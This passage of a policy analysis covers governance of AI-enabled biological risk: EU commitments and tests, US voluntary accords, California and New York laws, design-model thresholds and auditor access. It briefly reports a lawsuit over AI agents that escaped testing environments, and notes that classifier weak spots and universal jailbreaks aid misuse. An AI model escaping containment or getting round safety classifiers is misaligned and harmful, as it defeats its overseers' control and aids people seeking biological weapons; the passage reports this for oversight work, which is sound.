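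Having companies commit in advance to specific safeguards would probably do the most to keep safeguards current. For example, a company could promise to restrict virology assistance to vetted users once a model passes a specified test. This would be much easier for a regulator to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which leaves every decision until a launch date is near. The test could become outdated, as many biological tests already have, so the AI Office would need a way to replace it without letting a company choose an easier one.

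Common tests would make comparison easier. In February, the AI Office chose a group that includes SecureBio to develop evaluations of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). GovAI is also in the group, which gives it relevant experience but also an interest in regulators using standard evaluations.

### Voluntary commitments and state law in the United States

The main federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

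The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. At first, auditors may be able to check only whether a company follows its own policies. This is still useful, because a company might have a good rule about reviewing flagged accounts but too few reviewers to apply it. However, a company that follows a weak policy can still get a clean report.

The federal government can also act without a law on AI safety, as it did with its June order on Fable 5. Such orders are fast, but they are a poor way to maintain safeguards because developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen.

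California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The law covers risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both this law and the EU code.

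Developers must now follow their published frameworks, so a developer that ignores its own can break the law. But each developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion, which makes it a much stronger deterrent.

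California's incident-reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But for biological misuse, the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. A company that found a universal jailbreak or banned a suspected weapons researcher would probably not have to report either if nobody had been hurt.

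GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology. Near misses are worth reporting because, as in aviation, they reveal faults before anyone dies. The registry would also cover accidents caused by well-meaning people, such as hobbyists or staff at poorly equipped laboratories who use AI to attempt experiments beyond their training.

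New York's governor signed a similar law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. States can also sue. In November 2026, California asked a court to order OpenAI to adopt safeguards after at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The case does not concern biology, but a victory for the state could give developers another reason to maintain their other safeguards.

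### Biological design models

Most of these rules don't clearly apply to biological design models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that writes protein sequences may exceed the training threshold but produce none of these outputs. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* points out that this conflicts with the Act, which lists biological sequences among the features to consider when judging systemic risk.

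ESM3 is the obvious test case. Training it took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the first figure but a tenth of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compare ESM3's abilities with the steps towards a biological weapon, and conclude that its provider and others like it should have to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission could move some way towards this by changing its guidelines, without a new law.

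Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose going further in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. They find that design tools, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation are giving more people abilities that only state programmes once had. They recommend US federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories that, alone or in combination, pass set levels of computing power and biological capability. A modest design model connected to a robot could therefore face stricter rules than either would alone.

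Capability is a more important measure than training compute for design models, since some need far less computing power than a leading language model. It is also harder to assess, because judging what a viral design tool could do takes specialists, while counting training operations does not.

For systems above the thresholds, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want compulsory biological testing before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards and incident reporting. A federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the standards. The proposal would also require DNA makers to screen customers and sequences, judging sequences by what they do, and sellers of benchtop DNA machines to know who their customers are. These two requirements would also cover people using design models that are already public.

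Sherwood-Randall and colleagues acknowledge that compliance will be expensive, and propose tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from lawsuits for organisations that accept audits and red-teaming. These incentives would suit a biotechnology company but mean much less to a university laboratory, which pays little or no tax and rarely competes for such contracts. Public research grants would be a better way to influence university laboratories, and the Belfer report recommends making federal funding conditional on biosafety and biosecurity compliance.

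### What outsiders need to see

Any outside check requires evidence, and in biology some of that evidence is dangerous. Someone who knows exactly which subjects a safety classifier covers badly has a much better chance of getting past it. A good cipher, by contrast, stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, which is why cryptographers publish their methods.

In June, GovAI recommended that companies break down their safeguards' results by category of biological risk, because an average can hide a serious weakness. BioTIER reports such a weakness but deliberately doesn't name the subject area. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different readers. A regulator needs the full breakdown immediately, while the public could get it after the company has repaired the fault, or in categories too broad to guide an attack.

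Publishing summary figures, such as testers' hours, false positive rates and repair times, carries little danger at any time. A company that withholds them is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment or protecting a commercial advantage than protecting security.

California allows developers to remove material from published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the developer makes the initial decision about what qualifies.

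Outsiders with private access can judge whether a company is withholding too much. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). None of them is a biosecurity organisation, so the pilot cannot replace specialist review of the biological safeguards.

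The assessors also have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested when he promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, no standards yet exist for such work, and it expects to deepen the access over time.

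Access to employees would be particularly valuable for checking biological safeguards. Documents can show that a company has a process for reviewing alerts, but an employee who reviews them can reveal a backlog of, say, 10,000. That employee may not mention the backlog if they fear that managers will learn of the conversation.

Who chooses the auditor matters as much as what the auditor can see. An auditing firm that depends on one developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Under a proposal in a separate Belfer Center paper, the government would license private auditors and define the safety outcomes they must enforce. Auditors that approved poor safeguards could then lose their licences. The government would still need enough biologists and security specialists of its own to detect poor audits, and developers are competing to hire the same people.
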